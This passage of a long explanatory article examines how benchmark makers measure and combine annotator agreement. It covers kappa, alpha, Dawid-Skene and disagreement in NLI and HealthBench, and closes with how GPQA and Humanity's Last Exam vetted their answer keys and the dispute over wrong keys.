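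Other fields use different thresholds. In content analysis, where researchers code texts to draw conclusions from them, Klaus Krippendorff suggested in 1980 that values above 0.8 were good and that values between 0.67 and 0.8 allowed only tentative conclusions. By 2004 he called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". The SciFact annotators' 0.732 is therefore "substantial" on one scale, enough for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's 1980 guideline, and too low by his 2004 view. Artstein and Poesio conclude that deciding how much agreement is adequate is "little more than a black art".

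### Confidence intervals

A coefficient calculated from 100 items is an estimate of what the reviewers would achieve on many more items of the same kind. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range around this estimate. If researchers repeated the check on many fresh samples, about 95 percent of the ranges would contain the true value. With a large enough sample, the range is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Gwet gives formulas for the standard errors of kappa and AC1.

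For the mostly valid batch, kappa has a standard error of 0.18, so its confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.65, or from "poor" to "substantial" agreement. For the evenly split batch, the interval is 0.73 to 0.95. Both batches have the same number of items, but the interval is wider for the mostly valid batch because its kappa depends almost entirely on the ten items that at least one reviewer marked invalid. The reviewers disagreed on eight of those ten. If each had accepted one of the other's invalid marks, kappa would have been 0.54 instead of 0.29.

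With very few items, the confidence interval itself may be misleading. In Gwet's simulation with 20 items, the actual variance of kappa was 0.15, but the formula gave 0.03 on average, which would make the intervals less than half as wide as they should be. For alpha, Krippendorff recommends bootstrapping, in which a program draws many random samples from the checked items, with repeats allowed, and recalculates alpha for each to see how much it varies.

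Some papers report that agreement was "significantly better than chance". Cohen pointed out in 1960 that this is a trivial result, since anyone measuring reliability usually expects much more.

### Which items and which judgments the figure covers

Double-checking every item is expensive, so benchmark makers often have two people judge a subset and one person judge the rest. Agreement on the subset is a reasonable estimate for the whole benchmark only if the subset resembles the rest and the same instructions apply to both.

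Measuring agreement on rare labels requires a large sample. Artstein and Poesio report Krippendorff's advice that each category should appear often enough in the sample to produce at least five agreements by chance. If two reviewers each mark 6 percent of items invalid, they will agree on "invalid" by chance for 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.36 percent, of the items. Five such agreements would require about 1,400 items, three times as many as GAIA contains.

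Benchmark makers can get more faulty items into a small subset by choosing questions that look suspicious. This is a sensible way to find faults, but kappa may be much higher on that subset than on the full benchmark, for the same reason that it is higher in the evenly split batch.

In adjudication, annotators settle their disagreements by discussion, or a further reviewer decides. This may well improve the answer key, but agreement measured afterwards does not show how often independent people would reach the same answer. The SciFact annotators' agreement was 94.4 percent before they discussed their 14 disagreements, and would have been 100 percent afterwards. Artstein and Poesio add that long-term collaborators may agree because they know what the research is for, even if the written instructions are too vague for anyone else to follow.

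Agreement is inflated most seriously when benchmark makers measure it only on the items they kept because reviewers agreed. If the makers of the mostly valid batch keep only the 90 items that both reviewers approved, raw agreement on the published benchmark is 100 percent. It would also be 100 percent if the reviewers had approved items at random. Kappa is undefined here because its numerator and denominator are both zero.

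A looser rule for keeping items inflates the figures too. Suppose five annotators choose between two labels by tossing coins, without reading the questions, and the makers keep an item if at least four of the five agree. They will keep about 37 percent of the items. On those items, two annotators agree on average 67 percent of the time and Fleiss' kappa is 0.33, which is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale.

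Benchmark makers can avoid inflating agreement by reporting it for all the items that annotators judged, including those the makers later dropped. They can also ask new people to check the finished set, as OpenAI did when a third annotator answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions.

### A retrieval benchmark with two very different figures

The scale that annotators use to rate answers can matter a lot. *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?* (Fensore, Dhole and colleagues, June 2026) presents a benchmark of 5,872 questions with reference answers, which a language model wrote from web documents. The questions test retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for documents and then writes an answer from them. Two annotators independently checked 110 of the question–answer pairs, rating each answer's correctness from 0 to 3.

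Fleiss' kappa for these ratings was 0.47, which Fensore and colleagues call moderate agreement. They also report that 98.2 percent of the reference answers were acceptable, meaning a score of 2 or more.

Both figures can be true because Fleiss' kappa treats a 2 against a 3 as the same disagreement as a 0 against a 3. If nearly all the answers scored 2 or 3, the annotators could often disagree about which of the two scores to give and still find almost every answer acceptable. Krippendorff's alpha with squared distances would have counted a 2 against a 3 as a smaller disagreement. It would not necessarily have been high, though, because the disagreement expected by chance would also have been smaller.

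The 98.2 percent figure is therefore reasonable evidence that most of the sampled answers were usable. The kappa adds little support for that claim, because it measures agreement on the four-point scale rather than on whether an answer was acceptable. A separate kappa for acceptability would be very imprecise because so few answers were rated unacceptable.

The annotators also checked the category of 60 questions, such as whether a question needed a single fact or a comparison. Agreement was 28.6 percent, counting matches with either the exact category or its broader parent. Fensore and colleagues compare this with 12.5 percent for random choice among eight categories. But the eight categories are grouped in pairs under four parents, so a random choice would match the parent 25 percent of the time. If parent matches counted in full, agreement was barely better than chance. Fensore and colleagues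 advise readers to treat scores for the fine categories as a rough ordering rather than exact values.

### How much agreement a benchmark needs

Search researchers have the best evidence that a benchmark can be useful even when its annotators often disagree. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) repeated the early experiments of Lesk, Salton and Cleverdon on a larger scale. The data came from TREC, a series of evaluations in which many teams run their search systems on the same documents and topics.

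For the fourth TREC, NIST had one primary and two secondary assessors, drawn from a group of 14, independently judge the documents for each topic. Voorhees measured the overlap between each pair of assessors, which is the number of documents both called relevant divided by the number at least one called relevant. The overlap was only 42 to 49 percent. Voorhees then built different answer keys by varying whose judgments she used for each of the 48 topics, and ranked the search systems under each key.

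The rankings hardly changed, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.938 according to NIST. Kendall's tau is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so two rankings agreed on about 97 percent of pairs on average. NIST reports similar results with other topics, measures of search quality and groups of assessors.

The rankings can stay stable while the scores change because a strict assessor tends to lower every system's score, a lenient one tends to raise them all, and many other differences cancel out over 48 topics. The rankings would not stay stable if the disagreements favoured one kind of system. Artstein and Poesio describe a similar result for training data from simulations by Reidsma and Carletta, in which models could learn well from very noisy labels if the noise was random, but had trouble when the disagreements followed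 a pattern that the models could learn.

An answer key may be consistent enough to separate strong systems from weak ones but too inconsistent to show which of the strongest is best. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) repeats Voorhees's experiment with a TREC collection from 2019 and two new annotators per topic. The assessors again agreed little, but the system rankings again stayed stable. The study also scored the human annotators as if they were search systems, using the official assessor's judgments as the key. The scores no longer clearly separated the best systems from the annotators. Further gains at that level may only mean that systems have learned the official assessor's preferences.

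## How several judgments become one answer key

A benchmark that stores one answer per item cannot record a 3–2 split among five annotators. Its makers must turn the five judgments into one answer or drop the item. The rule they use affects how many faulty items and which sound ones stay in the benchmark.

### Voting, discussing and discarding

The simplest rule is a majority vote, which Rajpurkar and colleagues used for SQuAD 2.0. It works well when most annotators are right and their mistakes are scattered, but it is less dependable on close questions. If 60 percent of competent readers would choose one label and 40 percent another, a majority of five randomly picked readers will choose the less popular label 32 percent of the time.

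Adjudication considers the annotators' reasons as well as their votes. If four of five annotators skip the sentence about the clocks in the ferry passage, 150 wins the vote, but in a discussion the fifth can point to the sentence and change the result. A senior or confident person may also talk the others into a mistake.

Benchmark makers can avoid deciding who is right by discarding disputed items, as OpenAI did with SimpleQA. The strictest rule is to remove an item if even one reviewer objects. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, used this rule for serious flaws.

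Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are faulty, and each of three reviewers independently flags 60 percent of the faulty items and 10 percent of the sound ones.

| Flags needed to remove an item | Faulty items left | Sound items removed | Faulty share of the remaining items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6 | 244 | 1.0% |
| Two | 35 | 25 | 3.9% |
| Three | 78 | 1 | 8.0% |

The one-objection rule leaves the cleanest benchmark, but it discards 244 sound items to remove 94 faulty ones. The makers could make up for a random loss by writing more items, but reviewers probably object more often to sound items that are hard or unusual. If Mialon and colleagues had deleted every GAIA question that failed its check, instead of repairing some, the hardest level would have lost more than half its questions and the easiest level only a quarter.

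### Estimating error rates without an answer key

A majority vote gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. Weighting annotators by their accuracy would help, but measuring accuracy seems to require the correct answers, which nobody has yet. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the annotators' accuracy and the correct answers together. Their problem came from medicine, where several doctors may record different histories for the same patient.

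The Dawid-Skene model assumes that every item has one true label. It describes each annotator by a table of error rates, which lists, for each true label, how likely the annotator is to give each possible label. An annotator who approves too many faulty items therefore gets a different table from one who rejects too many sound ones. A program estimates the tables and the true labels in four steps:

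1. Make a first guess at each item's label, usually from the share of votes that each label received.
2. Treat these guesses as correct, and work out how common each label is and how often each annotator gives the right or wrong label to each kind of item.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Dawid and Skene call this procedure "slow but sure". Toloka's *DawidSkene*, a ready-made program for crowdsourced labels, alternates between the same two calculations.

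Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through step 3 with two unnamed labels, which could just as well be "faulty" and "sound". In their example, 20 percent of the items are faulty, and three reviewers have the following rates:

| Reviewer | Flags a faulty item | Flags a sound item | Verdict on this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Faulty |
| B | 65% | 30% | Faulty |
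| C | 90% | 20% | Sound |

The program multiplies the share of items of each kind by the probability that such an item would receive these three verdicts:

> faulty: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
>
> sound: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the item is faulty is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11 percent, even though two of the three reviewers called it faulty. It is this low because A and B often flag sound items, C rarely misses a faulty one, and sound items are four times as common as faulty ones.

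The model gives a probability for each label, so benchmark makers can send doubtful items for another check. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to crowd workers' judgments about which sense of a word a sentence used, with up to 25 judgments per sentence. Most of the resulting labels had high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the crowd's labels cost less than half as much as the trained annotators' labels.

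The estimates can be too certain, though. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, point out that the standard procedure often estimates an error rate as exactly 0 or 1, as if an annotator could never make a particular mistake. Their software starts from a weak assumption that annotators are right about 60 percent of the time, which keeps the estimates away from 0 and 1.

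The choice of method can also change which AI system ranks first. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended conversations with chatbots, annotators were unanimous about only 16.6 percent of responses. *STABLEVAL* (2026) tested how stable the rankings of six systems were when only some of the annotators were counted. The rankings were least stable under majority voting, more stable under Dawid-Skene, and most stable under the study's own method. However, a very stable method can still return the same wrong ranking every time.

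### Why independence matters

Step 3 multiplies the reviewers' probabilities, which is justified only if their mistakes are independent. That is, for an item with a given true label, one reviewer's mistake does not make another's more likely. The usual argument for having several people check an item relies on the same assumption.

Suppose three reviewers each catch a flaw with probability 0.6. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss 0.4³, or 6.4 percent, of flaws. Now suppose that a fifth of the flaws are invisible to all of them, perhaps because they learned the subject from the same outdated textbook, and that each reviewer catches the other flaws with probability 0.75. Each reviewer still catches 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent, of flaws overall. But the share that all three miss is now

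> 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³ = 0.2125

or about 21 percent, more than three times as many. Hiring more reviewers of the same kind hardly helps. Ten independent reviewers would miss about one flaw in 10,000, while ten reviewers with the shared blind spot would still miss a fifth of them.

Agreement statistics do not reveal this. On a faulty item, two independent reviewers reach the same verdict 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while two reviewers with the shared blind spot do so 70 percent of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × (0.75² + 0.25²)). The worse panel has the higher agreement because its reviewers always agree on the flaws that none of them can see. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a real project in which annotators marking names in texts tended to overlook the same hard-to-spot names, which inflated their agreement.

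Dawid-Skene cannot correct a mistake that most annotators share. Suppose every ferry item has two options, the correct answer and one that ignores the time difference, and three of five annotators always choose the second. The model starts from the majority's answers, so it will estimate that these three are always right and that the two who answer correctly are always wrong.

Shared mistakes are especially common among AI models, which many evaluators now use as judges. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 language models label the same items in three language tasks. The models' errors overlapped so much that the whole panel was worth only about two independent votes. Panels of five or seven gained 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points in accuracy when one or two of their most accurate models were replaced with less accurate ones that duplicated the others less.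 People's errors probably overlap less than models' do, but reviewers from one university department or one contractor may still have much in common. To find a mistake that the whole panel shares, benchmark makers need evidence from outside it, such as a source document, a fresh calculation or a reviewer with different training.

### When competent people differ for good reasons

Majority voting and Dawid-Skene both assume that an item has one right answer. That assumption often fails in natural language inference (NLI), a common test of language understanding. For each NLI item, the annotator reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis is true given the premise (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral).

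Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 100 sentence pairs from each of five NLI datasets and asked 50 people per pair to rate on a sliding scale how likely the hypothesis was. After removing unreliable raters and pairs with too few ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

If the disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair would scatter around a single value. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski therefore held back ten ratings for each pair and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. The flexible model showed a sizeable second group of opinions for 20 percent of the pairs. Where the two models differed, the flexible one usually predicted the held-back ratings better. People split, for example, over whether swatting something has to be forceful. Most pairs fit a single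 curve, so a single label may be reasonable for them.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, went further and collected 100 labels for each of the 4,645 items in their dataset, ChaosNLI. About two-thirds of the items come from two large NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and were chosen because only three of the original five annotators had agreed on them. The rest are the whole development set of αNLI, in which annotators choose the more likely explanation for how a situation changed.

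To screen workers, the researchers mixed in easy items on which more than 95 percent of people had agreed, and blocked anyone who got fewer than 75 percent right. They could not screen workers by their agreement with one another, because disagreement was what they wanted to measure.

With 100 labels per item, the majority answer changed on 25 percent of the SNLI items, 32 percent of the MNLI items and 11 percent of the αNLI items. In one SNLI item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral, so the original panel was too small. In another item, a person glides through the air under a huge parachute. The new annotators split 50–50 over whether it follows that the person is "falling to safety", and more votes will not settle that disagreement.

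Splits like this are also repeatable. When a separate group of 100 people labelled 200 items from each dataset, their label distributions were very close to the first group's. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the average distance was between 0.04 and 0.07, compared with at least 0.21 for the best language models of the time.

Some disagreement in NLI is still error. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to label 500 of ChaosNLI's MNLI items and write a reason for each label. At least a month later, the annotators read everyone's labels and reasons, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense. On 37.6 percent of the items, everyone who had chosen a particular label now rejected it. Without these labels, the items still had an average of 1.5 different labels each, down from 1.76. Since all the items came from a set chosen for low agreement,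 both errors and defensible differences are probably less common in NLI as a whole.

Experts disagree too. HealthBench (2025) is OpenAI's benchmark for medical conversations with chatbots. To test its automatic grader, physicians judged whether chatbots' responses met written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion.

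The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. They judged the criterion met 77 percent of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance, and their chance-corrected agreement is only about 0.37. Borgohain and Mariathas also quote HealthBench's own figure for agreement between physicians, 55 to 75 percent. That is lower than the raw agreement of 77.5 percent here, apparently because HealthBench's figure gives more weight to the rarer "not met" verdicts.

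Few of these disagreements arose because some doctors were stricter than others. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts and the criterion 15.8 percent, which left 81.8 percent that neither could explain. The type of uncertainty in the conversation made a clearer difference. Other physicians had already sorted some of the conversations by type:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
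|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| The medicine itself is uncertain | 13.4% |
| Information is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 28.0% |

Physicians were about twice as likely to disagree when the conversation left something out, but no more likely to disagree when medicine had no settled answer. Better-written items might remove some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it, because these categories explain only about 3 percent of the variation. A majority vote could not settle most of the disagreements either, since 94 percent of cases had only two physicians. No physician judged the same case twice, so some disagreements may be momentary lapses.

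Adding information does not always reduce disagreement. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters a whole paragraph instead of a single sentence, the ratings varied more. A longer passage can supply a missing fact, such as a patient's age, but it also gives raters more to interpret.

### Whether to remove disputed items

Some researchers regard disputed items as noise and would remove them. If people split 50–50 on an item, whether a system matches the key is largely luck. In ChaosNLI, models' accuracy fell from about 90 percent on the items with the most agreement to about 50 percent on those with the least, and Nie and colleagues doubt that trying to improve accuracy on the latter is worthwhile. Sometimes the minority is just wrong, and preserving its mistakes would not make a test fairer. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes a language task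 in which usually only one label was correct, but annotators disagreed because they had trouble imagining a different scenario.

The strongest objection to deleting disputed items is that it changes what the benchmark covers. Suppose a system gets 90 percent of the agreed items right and 50 percent of the disputed ones. If 30 percent of the items are disputed, its score is 78 percent. Deleting them raises the score to 90 percent, although the system has not improved. The new score covers only items annotators agreed on, but users will also give the system cases like the deleted ones.

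TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, keeps informal and somewhat ambiguous questions because people ask such questions in everyday conversation. A validator reported a disagreement or ambiguity on 6 percent of the items, and *TruthfulQA* (2021) warns that very small differences between models' scores may mean nothing.

Supporters of removal have a good answer to this as well. A disputed item with a single key tests whether a system agrees with the majority, which may have been three people out of five, rather than whether it can handle ambiguity.

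Researchers who want to keep disputed items therefore increasingly propose keeping all the labels too. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 15 teams built systems to predict human disagreement about sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and NLI. In one task, systems predicted what share of annotators would choose each label. If 60 percent of annotators call a reply ironic and a system predicts 100 percent, it is 0.4 too high on "ironic" and 0.4 too low on "not ironic", for a total error of 0.8. In the other task, systems predicted how each annotator would answer.

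A benchmark can also use both kinds of scoring. In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) tested models on five questions about 300 TikTok posts. Annotators largely agreed on whether a post was political and whether it concerned the state of Saxony, so the researchers scored these two questions against the majority label. On the other three, including whether a post was intolerant, they compared the models' answers with the spread of human opinion. Two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model did about equally well on the agreed questions, but the smaller one was much closer to human opinion on intolerance. In a second family of models, the largest did best on most measures for the disputed questions, so size had no consistent effect. The results show that a model's score on agreed questions may be a poor guide to its performance on disputed ones.

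Scoring against all the labels also has a weakness, because the labels include mistakes. If 40 percent of annotators answer 150 to the ferry question, a system that gives 150 a probability of 40 percent will get full marks for reproducing their misreading. A second round like the one in VariErr could remove some of these errors, because annotators who answered 150 would probably withdraw that answer after seeing the sentence about the clocks.

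Cost is another obstacle. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) recommends that benchmark makers seriously consider more annotators per item. Nie and colleagues paid crowd workers up to about five cents per label, so 100 labels cost up to about $5 per item. But benchmark makers could not find or afford 100 virologists for every question about a failed experiment.

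The case for removing disagreement is strongest when a question has a factual answer, as the ferry question does. The question's makers should find out why people disagree, then repair the item or drop it. When a question is about tone, offence or what a sentence implies, differences between people are part of what a system needs to understand, and deleting them misrepresents the task. Expert questions are harder to classify. If two specialists disagree about an item in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of research-level questions, one of them may have made a mistake or their field may not have settled the matter, and counting votes will not show which.

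## Questions that few people can check: GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

Few people can check an answer at the edge of a science, and most of them could also have written the question. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the best-known benchmarks of this kind, used these experts differently. GPQA paid two experts to answer each question without seeing the answer key. HLE collected far more questions, used AI models to filter them, and asked experts to read the ones that the models got wrong. Later reviewers have found much more to dispute in HLE than in GPQA.

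### Two experts and three outsiders

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA in 2023. The name stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", and the main set has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. People who held a PhD or were studying for one wrote questions in their own field. Each question then went through four steps:

1. An expert in the same field answered it without seeing the key, then read the writer's solution and commented on the question.
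2. The writer revised the question.
3. Another expert in the field answered the revised version and commented on it.
4. Three people with similar training in other fields tried to answer it, with unrestricted access to the web.

The experts earned almost $100 an hour on average, and the whole set cost about $120,000. The outsiders could earn large bonuses for correct answers and spent more than half an hour on each question on average, but they got only 34 percent right. Guessing would have given 25 percent. The experts got 65 percent right, according to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026).

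When an expert's answer differed from the key, either the question or the expert could have been at fault. Rein and colleagues therefore read all the experts' responses. In a quarter of the mismatches, the expert had explained how they went wrong. Counting those answers as agreement gives

> 65 + 0.25 × 35 ≈ 74 percent

which Rein and colleagues use to estimate how many of the questions have an objectively correct answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes the 74 percent as the experts' accuracy after leaving out flawed questions. In fact the calculation keeps every question and forgives the experts' admitted mistakes.

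The estimate could be too low, because some of the other 26 percent are probably sound questions that an expert got wrong without realising it. It could also be too high, because an expert who has just read the writer's solution may be too quick to accept that the mistake was theirs, and two people can choose the same option for different reasons.

One question about quantum computing is faulty, but people could still find the keyed answer. It refers to the Kraus operators of a state, but only a quantum channel, a process that changes states, has them. One term in the formula is also wrong. The first expert blamed their own wrong answer on carelessness and "liked the question a lot". The second expert noticed the bad wording, but only after the single round of revision had ended. A physicist who contacted the makers after the release could still tell which option was intended, because it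 had the mathematical properties that such operators need.

The outsiders' failures support the claim that a capable person can't easily find the answers by searching, but they are no evidence that the keys are right, since a wrong key would make outsiders fail too. The 34 percent average is good evidence that the set's answers are generally hard to find, but three attempts show little about any one question. Even if half of all such outsiders could answer a question, there would be an even chance that at least two of the three got it wrong.

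From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* argues that GPQA, though commonly described as a test of reasoning, tests information retrieval beyond what search engines can do. The outsiders' results cannot settle the question, because people from another field lack both the experts' knowledge and their practice in reasoning with it.

### How Diamond was selected, and what later reviewers found

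Model developers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if most of the outsiders got it wrong and either both experts matched the answer key or one matched it and the other had made a clear mistake.

This rule makes the experts' own scores on Diamond a poor guide to how other experts would do. Suppose 90 percent of experts can answer each question in one half of a set, and 40 percent can answer each question in the other half. Experts will average 65 percent. If the makers keep only the questions that two experts both answer correctly, they will keep 81 percent of the easier half and 16 percent of the harder half. Those two experts necessarily score 100 percent on the questions kept. New experts would score about 82 percent. They do better than 65 percent because most of the remaining questions come from the easier half, but they will miss some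 that the first two happened to answer correctly.

Selection has the opposite effect on the outsiders' scores, lowering them. Questions went into Diamond partly because the original outsiders got them wrong, so a new group of outsiders would probably do somewhat better on it.

The rule removes most faulty questions if experts don't share the writer's mistakes. Suppose 26 of every 100 questions are faulty, and experts answer those by choosing among the four options at random. Two experts will both match a faulty key one time in 16. If experts' overall accuracy is 65 percent, faulty questions will make up about 3 percent of those on which both experts match the key. But if a misconception is common in the field and each expert matches a faulty key half the time, the share will be about 15 percent. Rein and colleagues estimated that between 74 and 100 percent of Diamond's questions are objective.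 They guessed that few experts had matched a key for the wrong reason, but did not measure this.

Later reviews fit the more optimistic figure. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of solutions with subtle errors for research on spotting flawed reasoning, new experts reviewed the Diamond questions. *FindTheFlaws* marked seven of the 198 (3.5 percent) as unreliable because these experts disagreed with the question writers. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's original experts had already expressed doubt about the answer. A question could enter Diamond despite such doubts because the rule depends on which option the experts chose.

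*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) ranked 19,164 benchmark questions by how strongly models' answers pointed to a wrong key. Six of the 165 GPQA questions in the ranking were above the cut-off. On these six, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger models tended to choose the same wrong option. The study treats the GPQA keys as correct, because non-experts can't judge them, and attributes the pattern to well-designed decoys. But the same pattern would appear if the keys were wrong and the stronger models had found the right answers. Only someone who knows the subject can tell which explanation is correct.

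These few questions now matter because models score close to the maximum. In September 2026 the best model in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) scored 95.45 percent, which is nine wrong answers in 198. The top three models were within 0.75 percentage points, or about one and a half questions. With seven answer keys in doubt, the order of those three means very little. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

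The high scores are mildly reassuring about the rest of the answer keys. If many keys were arbitrary, models could hardly match about 189 of them unless they had seen the questions in training. However, models can also match some wrong keys by learning which mistakes question writers tend to make, and Rein and colleagues expect such learning to explain a growing share of any further improvement.

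### How questions entered Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, built HLE to be much harder than existing benchmarks. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, and *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) is a revised account published in *Nature*. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each, and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

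Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam first had to test each question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. Every model had to get the question wrong if it called for a short exact answer, as about three-quarters of the final questions do. One model could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions met these conditions and went on to human reviewers.

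The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields and chose which submissions to review. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, in which reviewers scored it against a rubric and suggested improvements. In the second round, organisers and reviewers approved the best questions from the first. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam results* reports that the first public release had 3,000 questions. The public set now has 2,500, and the makers keep others private to check whether models have overfitted to the public ones.

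HLE reviewers had each writer's answer and rationale, but did not have to verify the rationale in full if this would take more than five minutes. The *Nature* paper does not mention the five-minute limit and says that reviewers focused on whether a question followed the guidelines. This is a much weaker check than GPQA's, because a GPQA expert has to solve the question without seeing the answer, whereas an HLE reviewer could do the job well by checking that a question was precise, difficult and on topic, without finding out whether its answer was right.

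In addition to these two rounds, the makers had people solve a sample of the questions before release, and after release they ran a "bug bounty" that invited the public to report errors. They also compared models with and without web search, then removed questions whose answers were easy to find online.

### Why wrong keys survive a test that models must fail

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong. Questions with wrong keys easily pass a filter that keeps only questions models fail, since even a model that finds the right answer is marked wrong.

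Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys. The models all fail 16 percent of the 950 sound questions and 96 percent of the 50 faulty ones.

| | Sound questions | Questions with wrong keys | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| After the filter | 152 | 48 | 24% |

Although the contributors were right 95 percent of the time in this example, almost a quarter of the questions that pass the filter have wrong keys. The filter passes 20 percent of the questions, close to HLE's ratio of 13,000 questions to 70,000 attempts. The real figures may have been quite different, since some attempts were probably new versions of the same question. If reviewers then catch half of the faulty questions and reject no sound ones, 24 of the 176 questions left, or 14 percent, will have wrong keys.

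Filtering with a better model raises the share of questions with wrong keys. If a new model can answer half of the 152 sound questions and the makers run the filter again, 76 sound questions and about 48 faulty ones will remain, so 39 percent will have wrong keys. If the model could answer every sound question, almost all the remaining questions would have wrong keys.

SimpleQA used a milder version of this filter, but followed it with blind re-answering. GPQA likewise combined a test that outsiders should fail with one that experts should pass. A question with a wrong answer key is more likely to pass the outsiders' test, but it usually fails the experts' test. HLE did not apply an expert test of this kind to every question.

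The filter can also encourage ambiguity. A contributor may revise a question until the models fail, and making the wording misleading may be easier than making the problem harder. The offer of co-authorship and up to $5,000 gives even a conscientious contributor a reason to stop revising once the models fail.

### The dispute over biology and chemistry

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It reported that peer-reviewed evidence directly conflicted with 29 ± 3.7 percent of the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading* describes the method as a mix of human review and AI analysis. The headline is too broad, because biology, medicine and chemistry together make up only about 18 percent of HLE. A conflict with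 the literature also doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, and the confidence interval doesn't account for mistakes that FutureHouse's reviewers and software might share.

One disputed question asks for the "BUD" of a single-dose ampule from the time of puncture in a sterile environment. The BUD, or beyond-use date, is the time limit for using a medicine, and an ampule is a small sealed container, usually glass. The official answer is one hour. The question writer justifies it by citing chapter 797 of the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines. The writer concedes that immediate use is best practice but maintains that the chapter allows an hour.

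FutureHouse read the chapter and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to single-dose vials but not to ampules. An independent expert agreed that the correct answer is to use the ampule immediately. FutureHouse suspects that the mistake came from a slide on the California pharmacy board's website that can easily give the impression that the limit is an hour.

A reviewer with five minutes would have seen an official source, a definite number and a reply to the likely objection. To find the error, the reviewer would have had to open the chapter and check which containers the limit covers. A pharmacist who answered without seeing the proposed answer might well have said "immediately", which would have given someone a reason to check the source.

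Another question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that some chemists doubt it is noble because it may be too reactive, and that papers on the Earth's noble gases don't count it as terrestrial matter. Someone who took the question to be about naturally occurring gases would probably answer radon and be marked wrong. The dispute is about what "noble gas" and "terrestrial matter" cover, so no fact about oganesson would resolve it.

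The makers responded with their own estimates. Before release, they had recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of questions in full. Auditors, organisers and question writers discussed every suspected error until they reached a consensus. The makers then removed or revised similar questions and repeated the exercise on a new sample. They estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4 percent for the public set. Each sample had 200 questions, according to the *Nature* paper, so the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

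After FutureHouse's audit, the makers also had several reviewers check a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. The disagreement rate was about 18 percent, or 25 percent if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question.

| Who made the estimate | Questions covered | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE's makers | The public set, from samples | An objection, after discussion with the writer and organisers | 15.4% |
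| HLE's makers | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement after review by several experts | About 18% |
| HLE's makers | The same questions | One dissenting reviewer | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Text-only biology and chemistry | Direct conflict with published evidence | 29 ± 3.7% |

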